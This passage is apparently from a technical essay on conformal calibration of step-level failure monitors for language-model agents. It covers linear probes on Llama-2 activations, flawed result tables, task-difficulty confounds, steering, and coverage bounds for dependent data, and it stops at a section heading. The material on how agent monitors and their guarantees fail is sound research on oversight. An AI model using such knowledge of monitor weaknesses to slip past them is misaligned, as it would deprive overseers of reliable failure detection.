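Calibration needs two collections of rewards, one from $n_s$ successful steps and one from $n_f$ failing steps. For a new step with reward $r$, the nonconformity score is $1-r$ with respect to success and $r$ with respect to failure. The two p-values are then

$$p_s=\frac{1+\#\{\text{successful steps with } r_i\le r\}}{n_s+1},\qquad p_f=\frac{1+\#\{\text{failing steps with } r_i\ge r\}}{n_f+1}.$$

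The user picks two error rates, $\varepsilon_s$ and $\varepsilon_f$. A step gets the label "success" if $p_s\ge\varepsilon_s$ and $p_f<\varepsilon_f$, and the label "failure" if $p_f\ge\varepsilon_f$ and $p_s<\varepsilon_s$.

Both p-values depend on the reward $r$. As $r$ rises, $p_s$ never decreases and $p_f$ never increases, so the rule amounts to two cut-offs on the reward. Let $a$ be the lowest reward with $p_s\ge\varepsilon_s$, and $b$ the highest with $p_f\ge\varepsilon_f$. A step is labelled a success if $r\ge a$ and $r>b$, and a failure if $r\le b$ and $r<a$. Any other step gets no label. If the two collections overlap enough that $a\le b$, the unlabelled rewards run from $a$ to $b$ and are not unusual for either collection. If the collections are far enough apart that $b<a$, the unlabelled rewards lie strictly between $b$ and $a$ and are unusual for both.

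This is ordinary conformal prediction with two candidate answers, each calibrated on its own class. A step gets a label when its prediction set contains exactly one answer.

The following invented example uses 39 successful and 39 failing steps for calibration. Each reward comes from five continuations, and both error rates are 0.1.

| Reward | Successful steps | Failing steps | $p_s$ | $p_f$ | Label |
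|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 0.025 | 1 | failure |
| 0.2 | 1 | 9 | 0.05 | 0.5 | failure |
| 0.4 | 3 | 5 | 0.125 | 0.275 | none |
| 0.6 | 8 | 4 | 0.325 | 0.15 | none |
| 0.8 | 12 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.05 | success |
| 1 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 0.025 | success |

The cut-offs are $a=0.4$ and $b=0.6$. Suppose the eight steps of the paper-roll attempt had rewards of 0.8, 0.8, 0.6, 0.8, 0.2, 0, 0 and 0. The agent would be on track at steps 1, 2 and 4, and failing from step 5, where the drawer first appears. Step 3 would have no label.

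Eleven successes and nine failures among the calibration steps fall in the unlabelled range. If both error rates were halved to 0.05, only rewards of 0 and 1 would receive a label, and 24 of the 39 successes would be unlabelled.

### What the error bound requires

Kaur and colleagues prove that the probability of labelling a successful step as a failure is below $\varepsilon_s$, and that the probability of labelling a failing step as a success is below $\varepsilon_f$. For a truly successful step, the argument is

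$$\mathbb P(\text{label "failure"})\ \le\ \mathbb P(p_s<\varepsilon_s)\ \le\ \varepsilon_s.$$

The first inequality holds because the label "failure" requires $p_s<\varepsilon_s$, and the second follows from the usual rank argument. The accompanying condition on $p_f$ is wrong in the printed proof, but the bound doesn't depend on it.

The rank argument here needs class-conditional exchangeability, meaning that a new successful step must be exchangeable with the successful calibration steps, and a new failing step with the failing ones. No such condition is needed between the two classes, so both bounds still hold even if the agent fails twice as often as it did during calibration, provided that the rewards within each class have the same distribution as before.

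How far a user can trust a label does depend on the mix of failing and successful steps. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 late steps are failing. The bound allows 95 of them to be labelled "success", and only 50 steps are real successes, so about two in three "success" labels could be wrong. The theorem also holds for a method that never labels anything, so readers need to know the share of steps left unlabelled, which Kaur and colleagues do not report.

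They also do not say whether they calibrated on pooled steps or separately at each time step. They set both error rates to 0.1 at every time step, which is compatible with either, but they train a separate probe for each time step, which may suggest that they calibrated separately too. Pooling would bring back the problems of dependence and drift.

Calibrating each time step separately makes class-conditional exchangeability plausible, because each trajectory then supplies one case. But each time step needs enough cases. At an error rate of 0.1, a time step with only nine failing calibration steps could never produce a "success" label. Kaur and colleagues set aside about 277 trajectories for calibration in ScienceWorld and 570 in ALFWorld, which should be plenty for the early steps. Later steps have fewer cases, because the ScienceWorld agent mostly finishes within ten steps.

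### Where the first labels come from

The theorem assumes that the calibration steps are already labeled correctly. It is unclear how Kaur and colleagues first decided which steps were successful, and the meaning of the guarantee depends on that decision.

An alternative is to label each step by the attempt's final outcome, so that every step of a failed attempt counts as failing. *Foresight* (2026), which predicts robot failures, trains its detector this way because nobody had annotated when the failures began. But this would label the sensible early steps of the paper-roll attempt as failing, which step-level labels were meant to avoid.

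Outcome labels would also leave many steps without a conformal label, because the final outcome is close to one more random continuation. A step from which the agent has a 50% chance of success would end up in the successful and failing collections equally often. Suppose these chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across steps, and each step has five continuations. Then a fraction $(k+1)/21$ of the steps in successful attempts have exactly $k$ successful continuations. With a large calibration set, $p_s$ is $1/21$, about 0.05, for $k=0$ and $3/21$, about 0.14, for $k=1$. The same values hold for failing steps when $k$ counts failed continuations. At error rates of 0.1, only the third of steps whose five continuations all succeed or all fail get a label. Even with unlimited continuations, about 37% of steps would remain unlabelled.

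Success could also be defined by a cut-off on the reward itself, such as a reward of at least 0.5. The theorem would then hold trivially. All failing calibration steps would have rewards below 0.5, so $b$ would be below 0.5 too, and no successful step could be labelled a failure. Calibration would only remove the labels of some steps near the cut-off.

Labels from people avoid this circularity. For *FailureSpot*, researchers went through robot recordings frame by frame and marked when the robot first clearly deviated from its task, for instance by missing an object or getting stuck. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) treats the first critical error that the agent does not correct as the boundary between good early steps and steps already on a path to failure. With such labels, the bound would apply to something an outsider can check. However, these labels are expensive,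 and people disagree about them.

The ALFWorld calibration steps may all come from successful GPT-4 attempts. Kaur and colleagues begin with 2,851 training trajectories, exactly the number in the training set of Xiong and colleagues, who used GPT-4 to produce theirs and kept only the successful attempts. If the two sets are the same, their final outcomes supply no failing steps. And if the calibration steps come from GPT-4's successful attempts while the test steps come from Llama-2's own attempts, the two groups may not be exchangeable even within a class. Running Llama-2 on the calibration tasks would solve both problems, but Kaur and colleagues don't state whether they did so.

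### From labels to probes

Labelling a ten-step trajectory with five continuations per step takes up to 50 further runs, each from a restored copy of the environment. That is feasible in a simulator but not for a deployed agent. A linear probe takes much less computation because it uses only activations the model has already computed.

For each layer $L$ and time step $t$, Kaur and colleagues take the activation vector $h_t^L$ at the last token of the trajectory so far. The probe computes $\sigma(W_t^L h_t^L+b_t^L)$, where $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1, and the weights $W_t^L$ define a direction in activation space. If a probe can reproduce the labels on new tasks, a flat boundary separates successful steps from failing ones. Kaur and colleagues call such directions temporal concepts. Only accuracy on new tasks is evidence for them, because Llama-2-7B's activation vectors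 have 4,096 entries, and a flat boundary can almost always separate a few hundred points in that many dimensions, whatever their labels.

The theorem bounds errors in the labels derived from the reward. It does not cover the probe's output or the concept direction, or show whether the agent uses that direction to choose its actions. Even a probe that matches every label is not covered by the bound. In the example with 39 failing steps, such a probe would call one failing step successful because that step is mislabelled, and it could also call all nine unlabelled steps successful. It would then make 10 errors on the 39 steps, or about 26%.

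Calibrating the probe's output against trusted labels could extend the coverage guarantee to the probe. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) does something similar for language models that are not agents. It trains probes on the activations for the input, before the model has written anything, and uses a probe's prediction only when its confidence passes a conformal threshold. When the probes predicted the answers that models would reach after written reasoning, their confidence passed the threshold on an average of 37% of test questions.

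### Results in ScienceWorld and ALFWorld

Kaur and colleagues tested the probes on Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model they had fine-tuned on expert trajectories. The table gives the range of accuracies over the four layers they report. Familiar tasks are tasks from the agent's training or variations of them.

| Step | ScienceWorld, familiar tasks | ScienceWorld, new tasks | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 95% |
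| 3 | 93–100% | 92% | 85–90% |
| 4 | 100% | 93–100% | 60–75% |
| 5 | 100% | 94% | 65–85% |
| 6 | 100% | 92% | 60–80% |
| 7 | 83–92% | 73–80% | 60–80% |
| 8 | 91–100% | 75% | 75–90% |
| 9 | 91% | 75% | 70–80% |
| 10 | 100% | 50–100% | 75% |

They conclude that success and failure are linearly separable in the model's activations. They suggest that accuracies are lower on ALFWorld because its single final reward gives less precise labels than ScienceWorld's partial credit.

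The test sets behind these figures seem to be very small. All 36 ALFWorld accuracies are multiples of 5%, which suggests 20 test cases for each combination of layer and step. All 36 F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, are also possible with exactly 20 cases. An accuracy of 75% would then mean 15 right answers out of 20, with a 95% confidence interval from about 51% to 91%. For ScienceWorld, accuracies of 83% and 92% at step 7 fit 12 test cases, although Kaur and colleagues report testing on 360 familiar and 165 new tasks. Steps without a label may account for part of the difference.

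The ScienceWorld tables also contain an error. On familiar tasks at step 10, the layer 8 probe has an accuracy of 100% but an F1 score of 0.67, even though a classifier that makes no mistakes has an F1 score of 1. The F1 scores labelled familiar match the accuracies labelled new, cell by cell, so the captions of either the two F1 tables or the two accuracy tables are probably swapped. The F1 scores labelled new match the accuracies labelled familiar, except in the layer 8 row, which matches if its last entries move one column to the left. The F1 captions are more likely to be wrong, because the accuracies are higher on the tasks labelled familiar, as one would expect.

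A bigger problem emerges from matching the tables this way: always predicting one class can be as accurate as using a probe. At step 8 on new tasks, all four probes have an accuracy of 75% and an F1 score of 0.86. With so few cases, these scores are possible only if all the correct predictions were of the same class. Always predicting that class would have been at least as accurate. At step 3 on familiar tasks, an accuracy of 93% and an F1 score of 0.67 imply that only one or two of about 14 cases belonged to the class that F1 counts. Always predicting the other class would have been right 86% to 93% of the time.

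High accuracy in ScienceWorld is therefore weak evidence that the classes are separable. ALFWorld is more informative despite its lower accuracies, because its classes look nearly balanced. At step 2, between 9 and 11 of the 20 cases must belong to one class. The 36 accuracies average 78%, so the probes do detect some difference between the classes.

Kaur and colleagues make the same claims in the shorter abstract in the ICML 2026 listing and mention no newer models there. No corrected tables seem to have appeared by October 2026.

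### Task difficulty or the agent's own progress

The probes did best at step 2, when the agent had hardly done anything. In ScienceWorld, the agent's first response is always "OK". A probe that succeeds this early may only be detecting the task's difficulty from the instructions. The step reward would encourage this, since hard tasks have low rewards from the start.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows how large this effect can be. In one example, an agent attempted two programming tasks ten times each, solving one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that knows only each task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.900 for distinguishing failed attempts from successful ones across all 20, but it does no better than chance between attempts at the same task.

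The same thing happens in large datasets. More than 99.93% of the comparisons in a pooled AUROC are between attempts at different tasks or by different models. A predictor given only each task's difficulty scored 0.945 on the pooled measure and 0.500 within tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues then held both task and model fixed and tested several kinds of monitor. These included probes on the hidden states of two newer models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which had attempted 500 tasks ten times each. Early in the attempts, the monitors had within-task AUROCs of only about 0.50 to 0.55. The signal grew later in the attempts and was stronger for weaker agents, so it may well have been stronger for Llama-2-7B.

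This is a plausible alternative explanation of the early accuracies. It does not refute the temporal concepts, because predicting the outcome of an attempt differs from reproducing a label based on the step reward. To rule it out, one would run Llama-2 several times on each task and check whether the probe separates successful from failing steps at the same point of the same task. Calibrating on the difference in reward between two actions from the same history would also help.

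### Steering along the success direction

If the activations have a direction for success, pushing them along it might improve the agent. Kaur and colleagues tried this in ScienceWorld with representation engineering, which finds directions by contrasting two groups of activations. They computed the contrast between successful and failing trajectories and added it to the activations with a coefficient of 0.025, at step 3 only.

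| Method | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Steering at step 3 | 1.1% |
| Best-of-N sampling | 2.8% |
| Rejection sampling fine-tuning | 4.2% |
| Direct preference optimization | 6.8% |

Best-of-N sampling generates several answers and keeps the best. The two methods below it in the table train the model further, on its own successful attempts or on pairs of better and worse answers. Steering's gain is less than half that of the weakest alternative, though Kaur and colleagues call it competitive with these methods, which need more compute. On 360 familiar tasks, 1.1 percentage points would be about four more tasks solved, which could easily be chance.

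Kaur and colleagues show two cases in which steering helped. In one, the agent had to measure a temperature and sort a substance into the right box. Without steering, it did the steps in the wrong order and looped, apparently because it treated the thermometer as already picked up. With steering, it finished the task. The results do not include a control that steers by the same amount in a random direction. They describe the experiment as preliminary.

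### Newer models and other step-level guarantees

Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) come closest to a replication in *Doomed from the Start*. They cite the temporal-concepts work and train linear probes at each round of an agent's attempt, but their probes predict the final outcome rather than a label based on the step reward, so they test a related claim. In ALFWorld, the AUROC was 0.815 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.764 for Qwen3-1.7B. In the crafting game TextCraft, the same two models already reached 0.86 and 0.81 at the first round. Ruan and colleagues trained and tested on different tasks, which rules out memorisation of tasks, but the probes could still be detecting which tasks are hard. Their eight runs of each TextCraft task would allow comparisons within tasks, but their main results pool the tasks.

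Their guarantee applies to the probe itself. At each of the first six rounds, they stop the attempt if the probe's failure score exceeds that round's threshold. They set each threshold so that, with 95% confidence, at least a chosen share of successful attempts passes it. Passing every check is harder than passing one, so they search for a combination of thresholds that keeps enough successes overall, and can then test it on fresh attempts. If the combination stops none of $n$ successful test attempts, it keeps at least $0.05^{1/n}$ of successes, with 95% confidence. Certifying that it keeps 99% therefore takes at least 299 successful test attempts, and more if several come from the same task. In ALFWorld with Qwen-2.5-7B and a target of 95%, the method kept 94.3% of successes on average and saved 10.7% of the computation.

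Most other calibrated monitors compute a score at every step but, like *SAFE*, limit false alarms over a whole run. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) also does this, using a learned estimate of future success instead of repeated continuations, but unlike Kaur and colleagues' method, it does not bound failing steps labelled as successes.

*AEGIS* (2026) comes closer to a decision about a single step. A probe scores each step of a robot's run, and control passes to a stronger model when the score crosses a conformal threshold. Because coverage over all tasks need not hold at each level of difficulty, *AEGIS* calibrates separately for each level. The same approach could reduce the influence of task difficulty on labels for language-model agents, but each calibration set would be smaller.

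Katz, Braimah and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Preemption of Failures in Sequential Decision-Making Agents*, bound the rate of missed failures instead of false alarms. Their method issues a warning a chosen number of steps before a failure and keeps the rate of failures that get no such warning below a limit the user sets. The guarantee requires exchangeable episodes, but when Katz and colleagues deliberately broke exchangeability, the rate of missed failures rose fairly gradually.

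## Keeping ordinary calibration and bounding the lost coverage

When Katz and colleagues deliberately broke exchangeability, their rate of missed failures rose gradually. Several theorems bound in advance how much coverage ordinary calibration can lose when a sequence of scores departs from exchangeability by a limited amount. A user who would accept 87% coverage instead of 90% could then leave the dependence in the data, and might even calibrate on the steps of one long trajectory. The theorems measure the departure differently, and for the same data one measure can give a small bound on the loss and another a bound too large to be useful.

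### Swapping the new case with an old one

Let $S=(S_1,\dots,S_{n+1})$ be the $n$ calibration scores followed by the score of the new case's true answer, and let $S^i$ be the same list with the $i$-th and last scores swapped. If the scores are exchangeable, $S$ and $S^i$ have the same distribution. Otherwise one can compare them by their total variation distance $d_{TV}$, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if nobody could detect the swap and 1 if one could always detect it. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* proves that ordinary split conformal prediction satisfies

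$$\mathbb P\big(Y_{n+1}\in C(X_{n+1})\big)\ \ge\ 1-\alpha-\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_{TV}(S,S^i),$$

whatever the joint distribution of the scores.

A sequence can be far from exchangeable and still lose little coverage. Suppose an agent's steps are independent, and the correct label is "on track" with probability 0.51 at even-numbered steps and 0.49 at odd-numbered ones. A long enough record would almost certainly reveal the alternation. But swapping two steps is hard to detect, so coverage is at least 86% when the target is 90%.

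The same theorem allows weights. The user gives each calibration case a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, fixed in advance, and the new case has weight 1. Dividing by the total gives normalised weights $\tilde w_i = w_i/(1+\sum_j w_j)$. The threshold is then the lowest calibration score at which the normalised weights of all calibration scores up to that point add up to at least $1-\alpha$, or infinity if they never do. The loss of coverage is at most

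$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tilde w_i\, d_{TV}(S,S^i).$$

Weights are useful when the data drift, because recent cases then resemble the new one more than old cases do. A common choice is $w_i=\rho^{\,n+1-i}$ with $\rho$ slightly below 1. If the cases are independent and the distribution moves by at most $\epsilon$ per case in total variation distance, the loss of coverage is at most $2\epsilon/(1-\rho)$. For 1,000 attempts by an agent, in order of date, with $\epsilon=0.0001$, equal weights give a bound of 10 percentage points, and $\rho=0.99$ reduces it to 2. The effective sample is then smaller, since the weights add up to about 99. Setting all the weights to zero would remove the loss, but the set would then contain every candidate.

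Abrupt changes are harder to handle. If the distribution changed $k$ cases ago, the coverage loss is at most $\rho^k$. With $\rho=0.99$, this bound is still 37 percentage points after 100 cases and takes about 300 cases to fall to 5.

The table gives coverage at a 90% target with $\rho=0.99$. The first three rows use simulations of 2,000 independent points, and the last row uses recorded electricity transfers between two Australian states. The method in the last column also gives recent points more weight when fitting the predictive model.

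| Data | Ordinary calibration | Weighted threshold | Weighted threshold and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 90.0% | 90.7% | 90.7% |
| Two abrupt changes | 83.5% | 88.4% | 90.6% |
| Steady drift | 83.8% | 88.8% | 90.7% |
| Electricity | 85.2% | 89.0% | 89.3% |

Ordinary calibration had 89.9% coverage when the electricity records were put in random order, which makes them exchangeable. With the records in their original order, weighting both the model and the threshold also gave narrower intervals than ordinary calibration, because the model was more accurate.

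For agents, weights suit a slowly changing mix of tasks, with each attempt treated as one case. They could also help after a known change of policy, if the user gives less weight to older attempts. They are much less useful for the steps within an attempt, because neighbouring steps depend strongly on each other. In the paper-roll attempt, if the last step were moved to third place, the agent would act on the drawer before mentioning one, so anyone could tell that the steps were out of order.

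The problem remains even with scores, which contain less information than whole steps. Suppose each score is 0.9 times the previous one plus independent Gaussian noise. Swapping the new score with a distant one disrupts the correlation between neighbouring scores, so the total variation distance between the distributions of the original and swapped sequences is at least 0.49. With equal weights and a 90% target, the theorem guarantees at most about 41% coverage, and a longer sequence doesn't raise that limit.

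### Moving whole blocks of steps

Barber and Pananjady avoid this problem by moving blocks of consecutive scores, so that most neighbours stay together, and by deleting some scores to leave a gap between the blocks. With eight scores, a gap of two and a final block of two, they compare

$$(S_1,S_2,S_3,S_4,\;S_7,S_8)\quad\text{with}\quad(S_5,S_6,S_7,S_8,\;S_1,S_2).$$

The first list ends with the new score $S_8$ and the second with the calibration score $S_2$. Each list consists of a run of four scores and a run of two. If the sequence is stationary, meaning that a run of consecutive steps has the same distribution wherever it starts, the distributions of the two lists can differ only in the dependence between their two runs. If scores more than two steps apart are also independent, the lists have the same distribution.

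In general, let there be $m$ scores, with the new one last. For a gap $\tau$ and a position $k<m-\tau$, the two lists are

$$\Delta^0_{k,\tau}=(S_1,\dots,S_{m-\tau-k},\,S_{m-k+1},\dots,S_m),$$

$$\Delta^1_{k,\tau}=(S_{k+\tau+1},\dots,S_m,\,S_1,\dots,S_k).$$

For larger $k$, each list is a single run of $m-\tau$ scores, one ending at $S_m$ and the other at $S_k$. The switch coefficient $\Psi_{k,\tau}$ is the total variation distance between the two lists, and $\bar\Psi_\tau$ is its average over all $k$ from 1 to $m$. Barber and Pananjady prove that ordinary calibration loses at most

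$$\min_{\tau}\left\{\frac{\tau}{m}+\bar\Psi_\tau\right\}.$$

The proof compares the new score with each of the others in turn.

1. The set contains the right answer exactly when the new score is at or below the $1-\alpha$ quantile of all $m$ scores, its own included.
2. Deleting $\tau$ scores moves this quantile by a limited number of ranks. Going from the full list to a shortened one and back costs at most $\tau/m$ in the quantile level.
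3. The new score is the last entry of $\Delta^0_{k,\tau}$, and $S_k$ is the last entry of $\Delta^1_{k,\tau}$. The probabilities that the last entry falls at or below its own list's quantile therefore differ by at most $\Psi_{k,\tau}$.
4. So the new score's chance of being at or below the $1-\alpha$ quantile is at least $S_k$'s chance of being at or below the $1-\alpha-\tau/m$ quantile, minus $\Psi_{k,\tau}$. In any list, at least a share $1-\alpha-\tau/m$ of the entries lie at or below that quantile. Averaging over $k$ gives the theorem.

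If no scores tie, almost the same quantity limits how far coverage can exceed the target.

To turn this into a formula, Barber and Pananjady use the beta-mixing coefficient $\beta(\tau)$. It measures how far the steps before a gap of length $\tau$ and the steps after it are from being independent, again in total variation distance and for the worst position of the gap. In a stationary sequence, each of the two lists is within $\beta(\tau)$ of a pair of independent runs, so $\Psi_{k,\tau}\le 2\beta(\tau)$. For a fixed score that uses the current step and the $L$ steps before it, with $n$ calibration steps, coverage is then at least

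$$1-\alpha-\min_{0\le\tau\le n-2L}\left\{\frac{\tau+L}{n-L+1}+2\beta(\tau)\right\}.$$

The memory $L$ adds to the gap because two scores that are $\tau+L$ steps apart may depend on data only $\tau$ steps apart. A longer gap makes the second term smaller and the first larger.

A simulation led Barber and Pananjady to this form. Each forecast error was the sum of the latest $t+1$ independent Gaussian draws, so errors more than $t$ steps apart were independent. They gave the method the true regression function, used absolute errors as scores and averaged a million trials for each setting. Coverage fell short of 90% by an amount that looked proportional to $t/n$. The theorem explains this, since at a gap of $t$ the mixing term is zero and the loss is at most $t/(n+1)$.

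The actual loss can be much smaller than the bound. In the earlier example where each score was the sum of two neighbouring draws, the bound was 33 points and the actual loss was 4.

No formula based on the same quantity could improve on this one by more than a constant factor for every stationary sequence. To prove this for scores without memory, Barber and Pananjady construct a sequence that, with probability $b/4$, climbs by one at nearly every step, and otherwise consists of independent scores. When the sequence climbs, the new score is almost always the highest so far, and the set misses. With $b=0.2$ and a 90% target, one sequence in 20 climbs, and coverage is about $0.95\times0.9=85.5\%$, a loss of 4.5 points where the formula allows about 20. An agent whose transcript becomes steadily harder to score in 5% of attempts would produce a similar result. But the dependence in this construction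 never fades, so it doesn't show whether a sequence with short-lived dependence can lose as much as the $\tau/n$ term allows.

### How many steps the bound needs

If the dependence vanishes at a gap of 20 steps and the score has a memory of five steps, the coverage loss is at most $25/(n-4)$.

| Calibration steps | Largest possible loss | Guaranteed coverage at a 90% target |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25/46 ≈ 54.3 points | 35.7% |
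| 200 | 25/196 ≈ 12.8 points | 77.2% |
| 1,000 | 25/996 ≈ 2.5 points | 87.5% |
| 2,504 | 25/2,500 = 1 point | 89% |

With 1,000 steps, the user could calibrate for 92.6% coverage to guarantee 90%. With one 50-step trajectory, no calibration target is high enough to guarantee 90%. Returning every candidate would guarantee better coverage than the formula does.

These figures are for a scorer trained on other data. If the scorer was trained on earlier steps of the same trajectory, Barber and Pananjady's analysis requires a second gap, between training and calibration. At a 90% target, a second gap of 20 steps raises the 1,000-step bound on lost coverage from 2.5 to 2.8 percentage points.

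An older bound needs far more data. *Split Conformal Prediction for Dependent Data* (Oliveira, Orenstein and colleagues, 2022) showed that ordinary calibration nearly keeps its coverage on stationary mixing sequences. For scores without memory, Barber and Pananjady summarise that result as a loss of order $\sqrt{\tau/n}+2\beta(\tau)$, ignoring logarithmic factors. With $\tau=20$ and $n=1{,}000$ steps, the square-root term is 14 percentage points, compared with 2 points for $\tau/(n+1)$. Reducing the square-root term to 2 points would take 50,000 steps.

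The older approach does give stronger guarantees in return. Oliveira and colleagues show that the threshold is close to the right one for most calibration sequences, so they can also bound, with high probability, the share of correct sets over a run of test steps. Barber and Pananjady bound only average coverage, and coverage may vary widely from one calibration sequence to the next. This difference would matter to someone who calibrates once on a single trajectory and then uses that threshold for months.

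### Markov chains and thinning

A Markov chain is a sequence in which the next state depends only on the present one. Zheng and Proutiere (2024), in *Conformal Predictions under Markovian Data*, express the loss through the chain's mixing time $t_{\text{mix}}$. This is the number of steps after which the chain's distribution is within 0.25 of its long-run distribution in total variation distance, whatever state it started in. For chains that approach the long-run distribution at a geometric rate, the loss from ordinary calibration is at most of order

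$$\sqrt{t_{\text{mix}}\,\frac{\ln n}{n}}.$$

Their result also covers chains that begin far from their long-run distribution, whereas the formula with $\beta(\tau)$ requires stationarity from the first step.

Zheng and Proutiere also propose keeping only every $K$-th calibration step. This reduces the bound to order $t_{\text{mix}}/(n\ln n)$ if $K$ is about $\ln n/\ln(1/\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the factor by which dependence shrinks at each step. For a chain with finitely many states, they can estimate $\rho$ from the training data with little loss of coverage.

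Thinning a short sequence leaves few calibration scores. One test case was a random walk on a circle of 20 positions, in which the dependence shrinks by only 2 or 3% per step. With 1,000 steps, the rule would keep about one step in 280, leaving three calibration scores when 90% coverage needs nine. For a 50-step trajectory whose dependence halved at every step, the rule would leave eight.

Ordinary and thinned calibration both came close to their coverage targets in Zheng and Proutiere's experiments. They forecast changes in the euro's exchange rate against the Swedish krona from 43,200 one-minute records, and changes in French electricity prices from 12,960 hourly records. These sequences are hundreds of times longer than most agents' attempts in the experiments described so far.

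Two newer papers extend the theory to related methods. *Leave a Window Out* (2026) uses switch coefficients to analyse a version of the jackknife, which refits the model with some points left out instead of reserving a calibration set. The guarantee requires that the scores change little when the model is refitted. *Distributional Conformal Prediction for Markov Processes* (2026) gives intervals whose coverage holds for the chain's current state rather than on average, but only in the limit as the sequence grows.

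### Whether an agent's steps forget the past

Most language-model agents read their whole transcript before each action. If each data point includes that transcript, a late step contains an exact copy of the early ones, so a real pair of early and late steps is easy to tell from a pair taken from two different attempts. $\beta(\tau)$ is therefore close to 1 at every gap, and the bound gives no useful guarantee. Treating the transcript as the state makes the agent a Markov chain, but the state always grows and never recurs, so the chain has no useful long-run distribution to approach.

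Perfect memory can make the bounds vacuous even in a very simple process. *Valid and Efficient Split Conformal Regression for Time Series* (2026) examines the Bernoulli autoregression. In its standard form, each value is half the previous value plus either 0 or 1/2, chosen by a coin toss, so the binary digits of the latest value record every earlier toss. The mixing and switch coefficients both equal 1. At a 90% target, Barber and Pananjady's bound becomes vacuous once there are 11 scores.

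The paper instead measures dependence by how much a value would change if one replaced an earlier random input. In the Bernoulli autoregression, replacing the toss from ten steps ago changes the current value by less than 0.001, so dependence fades quickly by this measure.

Another option is to round the scores. If we keep only the first three binary digits, each score depends only on the last three tosses, so scores three or more steps apart are independent. Barber and Pananjady's bound then limits the coverage loss to at most $2/(n+1)$, although ties may make the sets larger. The same could hold for an agent, because a coarse score may retain almost nothing about what happened 20 steps earlier, even though the transcript records everything. The theorem with $\bar\Psi_\tau$ places conditions only on the scores, even if the scorer reads the whole transcript.

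Some lasting dependence is harmless too. Suppose 30% of tasks are hard, the scores always show which ones, and the scores within a task are independent given its difficulty. Then $\beta(\tau)$ is 0.42 at every gap, which makes the mixing bound useless. But the scores within a task are exchangeable, so every switch coefficient is zero. Calibrating on earlier steps of the same attempt therefore loses no coverage, because those steps are as hard as the new one.

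The main difficulty is change partway through an attempt. In the earlier example of drift, the right answers scored below 0.5 at the first 40 steps and above 0.5 at the last ten. If we calibrate on the first 49 steps and predict the 50th, the switch coefficient is 1 for 40 of the 50 positions, because switching any of the first 40 scores with the last puts a low score where there is always a high one. The bound therefore allows coverage to fall by at least 80 percentage points. True coverage is 50% at a 90% target, a loss of 40 points, so the bound overstates the loss, but the loss is still large. The paper-roll attempt also changed partway through, when the agent lost its way around the fifth of eight steps.

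Zheng and Proutiere's treatment of unusual starting states helps only if the agent runs long enough for its behavior to approach a long-run distribution, and most attempts end before then. Adding a "finished" state that the agent never leaves would not solve this, because the chain's long-run distribution would put all its weight on that state, and the guarantee would concern only steps after the attempt had ended.

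A better reply is to join many attempts into one long sequence, with a fresh transcript for each. If a gap of one attempt removed all the dependence, the loss with $K$ attempts of equal length would be at most about $1/K$, which is nearly the limit that Lee and colleagues' theorem gives for pooled steps. However, the mixing argument needs an extra assumption, because if every attempt has exactly 50 steps, anyone who can tell where one attempt began also knows where all later ones begin, and some dependence never disappears. When attempts vary in length, this information becomes less precise over time.

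That leaves agents that follow a routine for thousands of steps, such as handling a stream of similar requests. A bound of 2 or 3 points is plausible for these agents, provided the routine stays stable. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists reasons it may not: users adapt to earlier responses, retrieval sources change, tools create feedback loops and developers update the model.

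### Estimating the dependence

The guarantee depends on the value the user assumes for $\beta(20)$, because the true value is unknown for an agent. Zheng and Proutiere's estimator works for chains with finitely many states, and its error grows as the rarest state becomes rarer. An agent's rarest states may include the failures that matter most, and a single trajectory may not visit them. For the exchange-rate and electricity data, Zheng and Proutiere instead estimated $\rho$ from how quickly the correlation between values faded as the time between them grew. This is practical, but correlation can miss other kinds of dependence.

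In Barber and Pananjady's lower-bound construction, the scores in a single observed sequence are independent in 19 cases out of 20, and no test would find anything wrong with them. In the other 5% of cases the scores climb, which causes all of the lost coverage. A researcher would need to see many sequences to discover this, which for agents means collecting many labelled attempts. But with those attempts, the researcher could calibrate on whole trajectories, or on the same step of each, and would not need to estimate the dependence.

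Still, mixing bounds could help when labelled attempts are few but very long. Twelve attempts of 5,000 steps each are too few for whole-trajectory calibration at 95%, but they might be enough to check that scores more than a few dozen steps apart are nearly independent. The check would give evidence about typical behaviour, not proof, and the coverage would depend on that near-independence holding.

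### Use on agents and explanations

The September 2026 survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* states that nobody has yet studied how conformal methods for time series carry over to agent trajectories. It considers trajectories harder than ordinary time series because the agent's own actions shift the distribution, and it calls for explicit assumptions about the dependence between steps. Applying the bounds to explanations of those trajectories would be part of this unstudied problem. It would also require labelled explanations at many steps, whereas forecasts of prices and exchange rates get their labels automatically a minute or an hour later.

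Outside language models, *Safe Urban Traffic Control via Uncertainty-Aware Conformal Prediction and World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a mixing argument to a learned traffic controller's predictions, not to explanations of its decisions. The proof first bounds the total variation distance between the calibration scores and independent ones, but this bound grows in proportion to the number of scores. With 100 scores and a mixing coefficient that halves at every step, the bound can be close to 200. Total variation distance never exceeds 1, so this step establishes nothing about how nearly exchangeable the scores are. Barber and Pananjady's argument would be a better starting point because it compares only two blocks at a time, and its mixing term doesn't grow with the number of scores.

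## Adjusting the threshold while the agent runs

Mixing bounds depend on how quickly the influence of an agent's past steps fades, which is hard to establish. Online methods don't need to know this. After each step, they check whether the last prediction set contained the right answer and adjust the next set accordingly. Their guarantee holds for any sequence of steps, even one an adversary chose to cause errors. However, it limits only the share of sets that miss the right answer over a long run and gives no probability for any particular step. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes it as a weaker guarantee for this reason.

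### Adaptive conformal inference

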